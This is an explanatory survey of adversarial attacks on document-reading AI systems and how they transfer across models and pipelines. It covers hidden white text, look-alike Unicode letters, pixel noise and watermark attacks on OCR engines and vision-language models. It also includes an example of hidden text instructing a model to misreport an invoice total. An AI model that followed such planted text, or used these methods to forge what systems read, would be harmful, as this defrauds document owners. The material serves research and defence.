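# Do adversarial document attacks and defences transfer across models and input-processing pipelines?

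## How documents reach a model and where they can be altered

An adversarial document is a file that someone has altered so that an AI system misreads it but a person still reads it correctly. For example, a clerk may see the right total on an invoice while the program that summarises or pays the invoice extracts a different one. The alteration, or *perturbation*, may be in the pixels of a scanned page, the characters of the text, the layout, or parts of the file that never appear on screen.

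The subject grew out of work on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a photograph can change the label that a model assigns. Documents add a step that photographs mostly lack, because other software has to open a PDF or Word file and pass the language model a string of characters, pictures of the pages, or both. The *pipeline* is everything that happens to the file before the model receives it, and the *input route* is the form in which the document arrives. Pipelines can differ between products that use the same model, and even between uploads to a single product.

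### Four routes from file to model

Suppose a company receives a one-page invoice as a PDF and asks an assistant what it owes. The cheapest route uses an *extractor*, software that turns a PDF or Office file into text by reading the characters in the file's internal records, without looking at the rendered page. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) divides this job into three decisions. The extractor selects what to read, including whether to read footers and hidden text. It interprets stored values, which can differ from displayed ones. For example, a spreadsheet cell may store 1,000,000 and show $1,000. It also serialises the text, putting pieces scattered over a page into a single sequence. Each decision can make the extracted text differ from what a person sees on the page, and this difference is called an *extraction divergence*. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users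 See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that this can happen with PDFs because the format handles drawing and text extraction separately and its standard does not require the two to agree.

A second route uses *OCR* (optical character recognition), which recovers text from an image of a page. A renderer draws the invoice as an image, an OCR engine transcribes the image, and the language model receives the transcript. The model still receives only text, but that text comes from the pixels a person would see.

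A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can work directly from the page image, without a transcript. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two small VLMs, Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions about a document image without OCR. Cost is the obstacle to using page images everywhere. Li estimates that sending page images to a VLM costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text, and the gap grows with every page.

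Large commercial services mostly mix these routes, and the mix depends on the file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API (the interface other programs use to call its models) turns a PDF into extracted text and page images, a Word or PowerPoint file into text alone, and a spreadsheet into up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet plus a model-written summary. Anthropic gives its Claude models an image of each PDF page and the page's text, according to its *PDF support*. Google's Gemini 3 models receive a PDF's embedded text and page images, and other file types as plain text, according to Google's *Document understanding*. Saving the invoice as a Word file instead of a PDF can therefore change its route.

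A PDF's length can also affect whether the model receives its visual content or only its text. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude's chat application handles both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Liu and Ming found what looks like a similar switch in Gemini's web chat, which doesn't notify the user. They tested 25 ways of making a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. None misled Gemini in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 did when they padded the documents to 120 pages, most likely because the service had fallen back from page images to extracted text.

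Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's behalf, are even less predictable because they choose their tools each time they run. GitHub's Copilot CLI misread one of Li's rearranged slides in three of ten runs. Li attributes this variation to the agent inspecting the underlying file in some runs and using a standard extraction in others.

### What each stage keeps and discards

No pipeline contains every stage below. A text-extraction route has no renderer, while a page-image route uses a renderer to draw what the file describes but has no parser in the sense used here.

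| Stage | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Parser (inside an extractor) | Character codes, in some order | Usually colour, size and position; pictures; often the fact that text is invisible |
| Renderer | The look of the page | Character codes, invisible text, stored values that differ from displayed ones |
| OCR | Recognised characters and their rough order | Whatever it does not recognise as text; the difference between letters that look alike |
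| Resizing | Coarse shapes | Detail finer than the new pixel grid |
| Unicode normalisation | The identity of each character | Differences between equivalent codings of one character |
| Tokeniser | The codes it receives, grouped into numbered units | What the letters look like |
| Vision encoder | A set of numerical vectors that summarise patches of the image | Exact pixel values |

Services may resize an image before the model processes it, so the same scan can reach models at three different sizes in the examples below. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Anthropic measures images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and its standard-tier Claude models accept at most 1,568 patches. The scan needs 39 × 55 = 2,145, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307, which leaves about a quarter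 fewer pixels. Models on the high-resolution tier accept up to 4,784 patches and would take the scan at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and allows 2,500 of them for its gpt-6-astra model at "high" detail. The scan needs 34 × 48 = 1,632, so it would pass unchanged. At "low" detail, OpenAI fits every image for that model within 512 by 512 pixels, which would make the page about 362 pixels wide.

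Anthropic converts PDF pages to images on its own servers, and users cannot control the starting size of those images either. OpenAI sets the default detail for page images to high from GPT-5.6 onwards and to low for earlier models, so a developer who changes only the model's name may also change the image the model receives.

Text passes through small, mostly invisible processing stages before it reaches a model. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns different numbers to the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а, although most fonts draw them identically. Normalisation merges encodings that Unicode treats as equivalent, such as an accented letter stored as one code or as two, and its broader forms also turn full-width letters into ordinary ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so detecting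 the swap requires a separate table of confusable characters. The *tokeniser*, which splits text into the units a language model processes, also works from these numbers, so a familiar word with one letter from another script usually breaks into different and rarer units.

### Kinds of alteration, and what the attacker knows

Each kind of perturbation targets a different part of this pipeline. Pixel perturbations change colour values in a page image, either faintly over the whole page or more strongly inside a small region such as a stamp or logo. Character perturbations replace or insert characters without changing how the words look. Layout perturbations move visible elements. Li found that shifting text boxes on a slide, too slightly for a viewer to notice, can reverse the order in which an extractor outputs them. File-structure perturbations change what the file stores without changing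 the drawn page, for example by adding a hidden spreadsheet row or text in the same colour as its background.

How well an attacker can aim depends on what the attacker knows. Pintore and colleagues assume the strongest case, *white-box* knowledge, in which the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and preprocessing, and also knows the question that the system will ask about the document. Such an attacker can calculate how a change to each pixel would shift the model's answer, and looks for the noise δ that solves

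$$\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, L\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, q,\, y^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here *x* is the page image, *q* is the question, and ε is the most that any one pixel may change. The model's loss, *L*, is small when the model assigns a high probability to the answer *y\**. The preprocessing, including resizing, is φ. Because the loss is computed on the preprocessed image, the attacker finds noise that works after this particular φ.

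The sign γ sets the attack's goal. With γ = +1 and *y\** set to an answer the attacker chooses, the noise pushes the model towards that answer, which makes the attack *targeted*. With γ = −1 and *y\** set to the correct answer, the noise pushes the model away from it, and any wrong answer counts as success. Pintore and colleagues call this *untargeted* version "Denial of Answer". On an invoice, a company may well notice an untargeted attack, since a nonsensical total tends to fail the next check. In a targeted attack, the attacker can choose a false total that looks plausible.

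A *black-box* attacker can submit files and perhaps read the replies but has no access to the internals. Liu and Ming assume an attacker of this kind, who controls only the PDF, not the model, the preprocessing or the user's request. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a *source*, a model or pipeline they can inspect, and then tries it on a *target* they cannot inspect. *Transfer* also means the success of an attack on a target it was not built for, and the term applies to defences in the same way. An *adaptive* attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get past it.

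Pintore and colleagues point out that document models often have their own preprocessing, including compression, adaptive rescaling and layout adjustment, so even a white-box attacker's version of the preprocessing function φ only approximates the real one. Attacks through file structure need neither gradients nor a copy of the model. They rely on behaviour that many text extractors share, although Li notes that some of these attacks, including reordering, are more reliable when the attacker can predict how the target extracts text.

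### Measuring success

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted the attacker's version in 12 of Li's 50 trials, an ASR of 24%. Studies define success differently. Li counts a success only if the reply adopts the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. Liu and Ming count a construction as exposed if any attempt with it succeeds, so their 21 out of 25 measures how many kinds of alteration can get through, not how likely a single upload is to succeed.

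Models also make mistakes on unaltered documents, and these should not be attributed to the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore usually calculated over the *clean-correct set*, the questions a model answers correctly before anyone alters the document. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly on clean files, and an untargeted attack makes 30 of those 150 answers wrong. The ASR is 30/150 = 20%. Counting all 80 wrong answers out of 200 would give 40%, but 50 of those answers were already wrong before the attack. The choice of denominator matters for the models in *Counterfeit Answers*, since Pix2Struct scored only 51.27% on the study's unaltered invoices.

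That score is *ANLS*, average normalised Levenshtein similarity, the standard measure in document question answering. It is based on *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Changing "1,480" to "7,480" takes one substitution, so the distance is 1. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) explains that the distance is normalised by dividing it by the length of the longer string, and that the closest match counts if a question has several accepted answers. The similarity is 1 minus the normalised distance, which here is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. ANLS averages these similarities over all questions, so three answers that score 1, 0.8 and 0 give 1.8/3 = 0.6. An answer whose normalised distance is 0.5 or more scores zero. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), which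 proposed the measure, justifies this cut-off by arguing that an answer with half its characters wrong is probably the wrong piece of text, whereas a smaller difference is probably a text-recognition error.

Giving partial credit for small errors makes sense for OCR but understates the harm of fraud. If a total is forged to read 7,480 instead of 1,480, the victim loses 6,000, while the model's score on that question drops by only a fifth. Tests of targeted attacks on figures therefore also need to count exact matches with the attacker's answer.

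### One invoice, three alterations

In an invented example, a PDF invoice from a supplier called Arden Paper shows a total of 1,480. It has been altered in three ways that a person opening the file does not notice. A sentence in white type on the white page gives a different total, the capital A in "Arden" is Cyrillic rather than Latin, and faint noise covers the letterhead image.

| Alteration | Text extraction | OCR, then language model | Page image to a VLM | Text and page image together |
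|---|---|---|---|---|
| White sentence | Arrives whole | Lost when the renderer draws the page | Lost when the renderer draws the page | Arrives with the text |
| Look-alike letter | Arrives as a Cyrillic code | Usually comes out as the Latin letter | Lost, since the drawn letter is the same | Arrives with the text |
| Pixel noise | Lost, since the extractor skips the picture | Reaches the OCR engine; only its misreadings go further | Arrives, changed by rendering and resizing | Arrives with the image, changed in the same way |

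The entries describe typical behaviour, and each has exceptions. Some extractors filter out text that a reader could not see. Plain extractors do not. Li ran one on 28 crafted Office files, including some with white-on-white text, and its output differed from the visible page every time. If the hidden sentence is slightly off-white, a VLM might detect it in the pixels when a person would not. An OCR engine set up for Russian could still return the Cyrillic letter.

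The combined route delivers everything, but it also gives the model two conflicting versions of the page, and a carefully designed system could use the conflict as a warning. Experiments are needed to show whether a model does so, because *delivery*, the survival of a perturbation through the pipeline, does not guarantee that the attack succeeds. The chance of success is the chance of delivery multiplied by the chance that the model errs once the perturbation has been delivered.

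A filter that deletes background-coloured text stops the white sentence on the text-extraction route, but it lets the noise through on the page-image route because it has nothing to delete there. Blurring the page image may weaken the noise for a VLM, but it cannot help an extractor that never uses the image. A successful test of either defence on one system therefore doesn't show that it works on another.

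A defence can hold on one system and fail on another that receives the same file. The invoice suggests that this can happen because the systems turn the file into different inputs. The models may also contribute, since two models can interpret identical pixels differently. Holding the model fixed helps separate these causes. Liu and Ming sent their 25 constructions to GPT-5.4 through both OpenAI's own API and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The model was misled by 21 of them through OpenAI's API and 17 through Azure. Three of the four that failed only through Azure relied on odd geometry, such as tiny type or text placed off the page, which suggests that Azure's software removes or normalises such text before passing the input to GPT-5.4.

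## Theory: when an attack or a defence carries over to another model

The same model can perform differently behind two services, so a theory of transfer has to cover the pipeline as well as the model. The whole system is $f(T(d))$, where $d$ is the document, $T$ the pipeline and $f$ the model. An attack or a defence transfers if it still works after $T$, $f$ or both are replaced.

### Delivery, and success after delivery

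The attack success rate splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{delivery}).$$

Suppose an attacker sends 100 altered invoices to each of two systems. The perturbation reaches system A's model in 90 files and system B's model in only 30, and each model errs on 27 of those files. Both systems have an attack success rate (ASR) of 27%, but A's model errs on 30% of the attacks that reach it and B's model on 90%. If system B switched to an extractor that preserves the perturbation as often as A's does, its ASR would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

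The formula assumes that an undelivered attack never succeeds. This assumption is usually safe on the clean-correct set, because a model that receives the same input as before should give the same answer. It can fail if the model's answers vary from run to run, or if the pipeline removes the perturbation but damages the text around it.

Both probabilities also have to come from the same files. Suppose half the files carry strong noise, which survives the pipeline 90% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time. The other half carry faint noise, which survives 10% of the time and then succeeds 20% of the time. The true ASR is (0.72 + 0.02)/2 = 37%. Multiplying the average delivery rate by the average success rate gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, because it ignores that most of the files that get through carry strong noise.

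### Small changes to pixels

Pixel noise often arrives weakened, so a yes-or-no idea of delivery is too coarse for it. Calculus gives a finer one. Let $\ell$ be the model's loss on the correct answer, and let $g$ be its gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each value the model receives increases. The pipeline's *Jacobian*, $J_T$, is the matrix of its local sensitivities: how much each output value changes per unit of change in each input pixel. A small perturbation $\delta$ leaves the pipeline as roughly $J_T\delta$, so the loss changes by

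$$\Delta \ell \approx g^{\top} J_T\, \delta .$$

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses the same chain rule for a classifier behind an image filter. If $J_T\delta = 0$, the pipeline has removed the perturbation, so the model's sensitivity no longer matters. For example, averaging two neighbouring pixels cancels a change of +4 to one and −4 to the other, but passes on a change of +4 to both.

The attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, $h = J_T^{\top} g$. With only a source to work on, the attacker computes the source's gradient $\hat h$ instead and moves the document a distance $\varepsilon$ along it. On the target, the loss then changes by

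$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4, an attack built directly on the target raises the loss by 2. An attack from a source with a cosine of 0.25 raises it by 0.5. If the gradients are perpendicular the attack does nothing, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the correct answer more likely. Two systems with the same model can have poorly aligned gradients, because their pipelines may preserve different directions.

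The approximation holds for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the loss is nearly linear. It also measures the perturbation by its overall length. If the limit is instead on how much each pixel can change, as in Pintore and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the measure of alignment changes slightly.

### Which sources produce attacks that transfer

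This formula, without a separate pipeline term, comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They derive two factors from it, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment of the source's and target's gradients. They add a third, the variability of the source's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point varies when the source is retrained on new samples of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may be exploiting something that arose by chance in one training run.

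To test this, they trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. Attacks tended to transfer better when the source's and target's gradients were better aligned. Simple, smooth models made better sources on average than complex ones, even with a fifth of the training data. The main findings also held for Android malware. However, the classifiers were small, and gradient sizes could be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. An attacker also cannot measure alignment with a target whose internals are hidden.

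*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) shows that the alignment of source and target gradients at the unaltered image isn't enough to predict transfer. Jiang and Chen studied a common attack setting that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. On photographs, it raised average transfer from an ordinary source from 44.0% to 58.6%, but lowered transfer from an *adversarially trained* source, one trained on attacked examples to make it robust, from 76.0% to 65.7%. For both kinds of source, the setting changed gradient agreement at the unaltered images by less than 0.01 on average. Each attack took ten steps, and the gradients at the start may be a poor guide to later ones. Jiang and Chen tentatively suggest that random resizing averages out noise in an ordinary model's gradient, while an adversarially trained model's gradient has little noise to remove, so resizing only pushes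 it off course.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Gradient alignment describes when an attack transfers, but not why separately trained models have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to *non-robust features* in the data, which are patterns that help predict the right label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one model reverses it for others.

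In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each one until a standard model assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A model trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. They then trained five network designs on a similar set. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks generated on the original model.

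Adversarially trained source models do not fit this view neatly. They rely less on non-robust features, so their attacks might be expected to transfer poorly to ordinary models. But in Jiang and Chen's tests, very light adversarial training raised transfer to one target from 41.2% to 88.4%, and heavier training brought it back down to 44.4%. One explanation, from *Defense That Attacks* (2025), is that adversarially trained models concentrate on broad, meaningful parts of an image, which other models also use.

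Another possibility is that light training first removes weaknesses that no other model shares. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call attacks on such weaknesses *adversarial bugs*, because they exploit irregularities in one trained network rather than patterns in the data. The researchers identified these bugs by training copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an attack on the original also affected the copies. When each pixel could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies, compared with only 0.2% at a limit of 8/255.

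Crawford and colleagues also built attacks designed to fool the model but not the copies. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the model returned to the correct label on 85.7% of these images, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. Attacks that transfer between models may therefore also be more likely to survive a pipeline, which would make delivery and success after delivery rise together. This evidence comes from small photographs and from transformations used in the network's training, so a document pipeline could behave differently.

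Another explanation for transfer is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that this overlap is enough to explain adversarial examples, including their transfer. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in tiny networks that had to identify the largest of several sums. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged the same features differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% did. In this toy setting, attacks transferred reliably only when the networks arranged their shared features alike. Stevinson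 and colleagues regard superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability among several.

The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used synthetic data in which the robust and non-robust features were known in advance. Adversarial training removed exactly the non-robust features, so the model had fewer features to pack together and showed less superposition.

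### Text and images in vision-language models

Researchers have found that *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, often transfer between models as text but seldom as images. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to whether the attack changes the input or the model's internal representation. They consider two networks that compute the same function, but one stores its internal representations as a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input affects both networks in the same way, but a change to the internal representation doesn't, because the rotation gives it a different direction in the second network. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the effect on the second network averages about 1% of the size of the effect on the first, and is as likely to help the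 attack as to hinder it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM like a change to its internal representation. In the VLMs they studied, an encoder processes the image, and a *projector* then converts the result into a form the language model can use. No two of the models represented images similarly after the projector. By contrast, text attacks built on two of these VLMs had success rates of up to 100% on some of 14 other VLMs, but failed completely on some.

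However, the comparison with internal representations is an analogy, because pixels are also inputs. The proof covers them too, so two VLMs that responded identically to every image would share every pixel attack. The explanation therefore depends on the measured differences between projectors, and Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process text and images together from the start. For documents, the explanation suggests that altered characters should transfer between models more readily than pixel noise, provided the pipelines pass those characters to the models. Jailbreak experiments can't establish whether this is true, because making a model misread a total is a different task from making it ignore its safety training.

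### Parsers and tokenisers

Gradients don't apply to parsers and tokenisers, because character codes are discrete. A letter can be a Latin a or a Cyrillic а, but nothing in between. Even when a file stores a continuous value, such as a font size, an extractor usually compares it with a threshold. For example, an extractor that drops text smaller than 1 point keeps a sentence at 1.01 points but drops one at 0.99 points. A tiny change in size has no effect unless it crosses the threshold, so the derivative is zero on either side and an attacker can't use it to find the threshold.

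Demontis and colleagues found the same behaviour in a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel value exceeded 0.002, and a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer from 9 to 8. Although a random forest has no gradients, attacks built on other models worked well against it because they altered nearly every pixel and so crossed many thresholds. The forests were much more robust when the attack could change only a few features, as with the malware.

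Transfer between parsers therefore depends on whether they share a rule. If an attack succeeds on 60% of trials across ten parsers, it may succeed every time on six and never on the other four. In that case, repeating the test on the same parser adds almost no information, and it is much more informative to test another parser. A software update can also make an attack that always succeeded on a parser fail every time. Coding agents are an exception because their choice of tool can vary between trials.

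All-or-nothing behaviour applies mainly to delivery. Once a tokeniser has split an altered word into unusual units, the model processes them with continuous arithmetic and may still interpret the word correctly. An attacker with access to the model can use gradients to find promising replacements, as Gupta and colleagues did for their text attacks, but has to try each one to learn its effect. OCR combines both kinds of behaviour. Noise on the page gradually changes the engine's internal scores, but the language model's input stays the same until the engine reads a character differently.

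### When a defence carries over

A filter lowers the probability that hidden text reaches the model, so its benefit depends on how often the text would reach the model without it. Suppose a text-extraction route delivers hidden text in 90% of files, and the attack succeeds in half of those cases. A filter that cuts delivery to 10% reduces the ASR from 45% to 5%. If a page-image route delivers the same text in only 2% of files, the ASR starts at 1%, and the filter can reduce it by at most one percentage point.

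For pixel noise, an input filter multiplies the model's gradient by the filter's own Jacobian, while adversarial training changes the model's gradient itself. A company that replaces its model therefore keeps the filter but loses the benefit of adversarial training. The filter helps the new model only if it removes noise in directions to which that model is sensitive.

Attacks built against one defence can also work against others. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested *purifiers*, filters that try to clean an image before a classifier receives it. They used the same classifier throughout and changed only the purifier. With changes to each pixel limited to 4/255, attacks built through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against others based on blurring, compression or generative models. An attacker who breaks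 a public purifier may therefore also break private ones. The shared classifier alone doesn't explain this result, since attacks built through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. They didn't test whether attacks still transfer when the classifier changes as well.

Guesmi and Shafique tried to prevent this kind of transfer by training a set of filters whose gradients point in different directions. They measure the similarity of two filters by the squared cosine between their gradients and argue that a low value limits transfer. In the first-order formula, however, the transferred effect depends on the cosine itself, so a cosine of 0.3 leaves 30% of the direct effect, not 9%. Squaring also discards the sign, so two filters with exactly opposite gradients count as perfectly similar, although an attack on one would help the other. The theory therefore gives a weaker guarantee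 than it appears to, but the filters may still work, and Guesmi and Shafique report gains even against adaptive attacks.

### Four reasons a system may appear to resist

A low attack success rate often indicates that the perturbation never reached the model. Testers can check this by inspecting the text or image that the model received. If a commercial service doesn't reveal that input, they can ask the model to transcribe the page as a rough substitute. A system that is protected only because its pipeline blocks the perturbation may become vulnerable as soon as the pipeline changes.

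A transferred attack may also have a low success rate because it is weak or because it was built on a source model that doesn't match the target. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same attack on the same pair of models with two software libraries, whose default settings differed, and recorded success rates of 68.6% and 42.2%. To help distinguish a poor match from a resistant target, Wang and colleagues divide the success rate of the transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the target. If the transferred attack succeeds 20% of the time and the direct one 25%, the ratio is 0.8, and the target resists both. If the direct attack succeeds every time, the ratio is 0.2, and the transferred attack's low success rate reflects the source. This test requires access to the target's internals and a strong direct attack. *Gradient masking*, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing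 the weakness, can also lower a direct attack's success rate.

Some models are too weak to follow the attack. Hidden text might tell a model to convert an invoice total into another currency and report only the result. A small model may answer correctly because it can't do the conversion, and a more capable replacement may then follow the instruction in the same file. Giving the model the same task as an ordinary request shows whether it can do it. The clean-correct set doesn't reveal this, because a model can read every invoice correctly and still be unable to carry out the attacker's instruction.

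A model is robust if it answers correctly even though the perturbation reaches it, the attack is strong, and the model is capable of doing what the attacker wants. For example, a model that receives both a visible total of 1,480 and a hidden total of 7,480 might report 1,480 and warn the user about the other figure. That result would apply only to the kinds of perturbation tested, and an adaptive attacker could look for others.

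## Experiments with altered page images across OCR engines and vision-language models

The first pixel attacks on documents targeted OCR engines and did not transfer. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine whose newer version reads a whole line at a time with a neural network. With full access to the model, they searched for faint changes to the image of a word that would make Tesseract output the word's opposite. They tried 120 pairs of opposites in 16 font styles, and in most styles Tesseract returned the chosen word more than 90% of the time. In a real email about Afghanistan, altering one word in two places made Tesseract read an increase in American troops as a decrease.

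The same images did not fool GOCR, OCRopus or Tesseract's older version. GOCR and the older Tesseract split each line into letters and classify them one by one, unlike the newer Tesseract, the source model, which reads with a recurrent neural network. OCRopus also uses a recurrent neural network, but it first *binarises* the page, turning every pixel either black or white. If the cut-off is 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a light grey pixel that the attacker has darkened from 230 to 200 still comes out white. Song and Shmatikov attribute the attack's failure on OCRopus to this step, which they say destroys almost all of the perturbation.

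Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running OCRopus without binarisation, and they give no success rates for the other engines. The attack was also fragile on Tesseract itself. An altered word stopped working when pasted into another document, because the network processes each word in the context of its neighbours. Stronger noise did not help, because Tesseract returns no text for images that are too noisy. One altered word still worked after printing and scanning, with a perturbation about five times as large as in the digital version.

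### Errors transfer more easily than chosen answers

Two years later, in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) tested whether images altered to fool an open-source Chinese OCR engine would also fool Tesseract. They hid most of the perturbations in the shape of a watermark. In each of 158 sentences, they tried to make the engine misread one character as a similar-looking one that changed the meaning, such as turning "drive on the left" into "drive on the right". Depending on the version of the attack, Tesseract's output was wrong for 83.5% to 100% of the images, but it contained the attacker's chosen text for at most 19.6%.

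Part of the gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one arises because the source engine recognises 5,989 characters, so it can misread a character in thousands of ways, only one of which is the attacker's target. Blurring the images before the source engine read them had a similar effect, because a chosen misreading depends on fine detail, while almost any damage will produce an error. One common filter cut the success of a targeted watermark from 60.8% to 1.3%, while the share of images with any error rose from 61.4% to 98.7%.

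It is less clear that the errors on Tesseract were due to transfer. The same watermark caused errors in 61.4% of images on the engine it was built for and in 88.0% on Tesseract. The higher rate on Tesseract probably means that it handles noise badly, a possibility Chen and Xu acknowledge. Even an ordinary watermark, with no optimisation, caused errors in 17.1% of images on Tesseract. A test with random noise of the same strength would have helped to settle this, but they report none.

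### Layout-aware models and the value of a random control

Companies often pass OCR output to a second, layout-aware model, which receives the text, bounding boxes (rectangles marking the position of each word or line) and usually the page image. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, built attacks on one such model, LayoutLMv3, and tried them on three others. Their strongest attack shifted the boxes, moved the pixels inside them to match, and replaced a tenth of the characters. They also made random changes of the same kinds, within the same limits.

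The table shows drops in F1 on FUNSD, a set of scanned forms. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of fields a model finds with the share of its findings that are right.

| Model | Random changes | Attack built on LayoutLMv3 | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (source) | 28.9 | 29.2 | 0.3 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 40.8 | 55.5 | 14.7 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 49.1 | 53.6 | 4.5 |
| ERNIE-Layout | 4.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

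Random changes account for 40.8 points of the 55.5-point drop on LayoutLMv2 and for nearly all of the drop on GeoLayoutLM. Even on the source model, optimising the attack added almost nothing on these forms, although it added about five points on a set of receipts. The large drops therefore mostly reflect how badly LayoutLMv2 and GeoLayoutLM handle corrupted input of any kind. ERNIE-Layout handles it well. Nguyen Tien and Le put all its drops under 7%, although their own results include one of 7.5 points, for shifted boxes alone.

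Their attack also assumes that the attacker can edit the OCR output the model receives. Someone who can only submit a file would first have to make an OCR engine produce the altered boxes and characters.

### Models that read the page directly

Attackers can target VLMs more directly. Pintore and colleagues tried their white-box attack on 1,000 invoice images. With noise over the whole page, Pix2Struct gave the attacker's chosen answer to one question nearly 100% of the time, and Donut just under 80%. Donut was harder to attack than these figures suggest, because the researchers let each pixel change four times as much as for Pix2Struct, ran five times as many steps and had to design a special loss function. When they confined the noise to a small square in one corner, success stayed near 100% on Pix2Struct but fell below 20% on Donut. The chosen answers were stock phrases such as "Unclear",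 so the experiment didn't test whether a false total would work equally well.

Pintore and colleagues left transfer between Pix2Struct and Donut to future work. There are reasons to expect little transfer. Pix2Struct draws the question onto the top of the page and rescales the resulting image proportionally, while Donut resizes the page to fit a fixed canvas and pads the edges. The same noise would therefore reach the two models at different scales and in different positions. Noise that spoiled the answer to one question also usually left the other answers on the page intact.

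Similar methods work against search. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, added a single altered page image to a document collection. The image appeared in the top ten results for 41.9% of queries with the retriever DSE and 26.4% with ColPali. These are also direct attacks, so the difference between the two rates reflects how hard each retriever is to attack and doesn't measure transfer.

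### A watermark that needs no question

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents WASP, an attack that does not require knowing the question in advance. WASP repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across the page, covering about 8% of it, and then adjusts only the pixels inside the letters. The attacker needs white-box access to the vision encoder and the projector, but does not use the language model to build the attack.

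WASP tries to make the vectors that these two parts produce for the watermarked page as unlike those for the clean page as possible. For patch *i*, let $z_i^c$ be the clean vector and $z_i^a$ the attacked one. The remaining similarity is

$$\ell_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(z_i^c, z_i^a)\big),$$

which is 1 if the vectors still point the same way and 0 once they are perpendicular. Simply averaging this over the page has a weakness. If most patches are already disrupted, the average looks good to the attacker even though one paragraph remains perfectly readable to the model. Han and colleagues therefore divide the page into *R* regions, take the mean similarity $s_r$ in each, and minimise

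$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{\beta s_r}\Big), \qquad \beta = 10 .$$

For two regions at 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5, but this formula gives 0.83, so the attack keeps targeting the region that the model can still read. The change raised direct success from 87.6% to 96.8% on Qwen2.5-VL but only from 69.7% to 71.9% on InternVL2.5, both Chinese open-weight models.

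The controls are the best part of the study. The researchers tested each page with an ordinary watermark, with random noise inside the same letters, and with the optimised pixels. They matched the strength of the noise to that of the attack. The test used 5,349 questions about 1,285 scanned pages, and each model's attack success rate was calculated only on the questions it had answered correctly from the clean pages.

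| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| With random noise | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| With optimised pixels | 96.81% | 71.93% |

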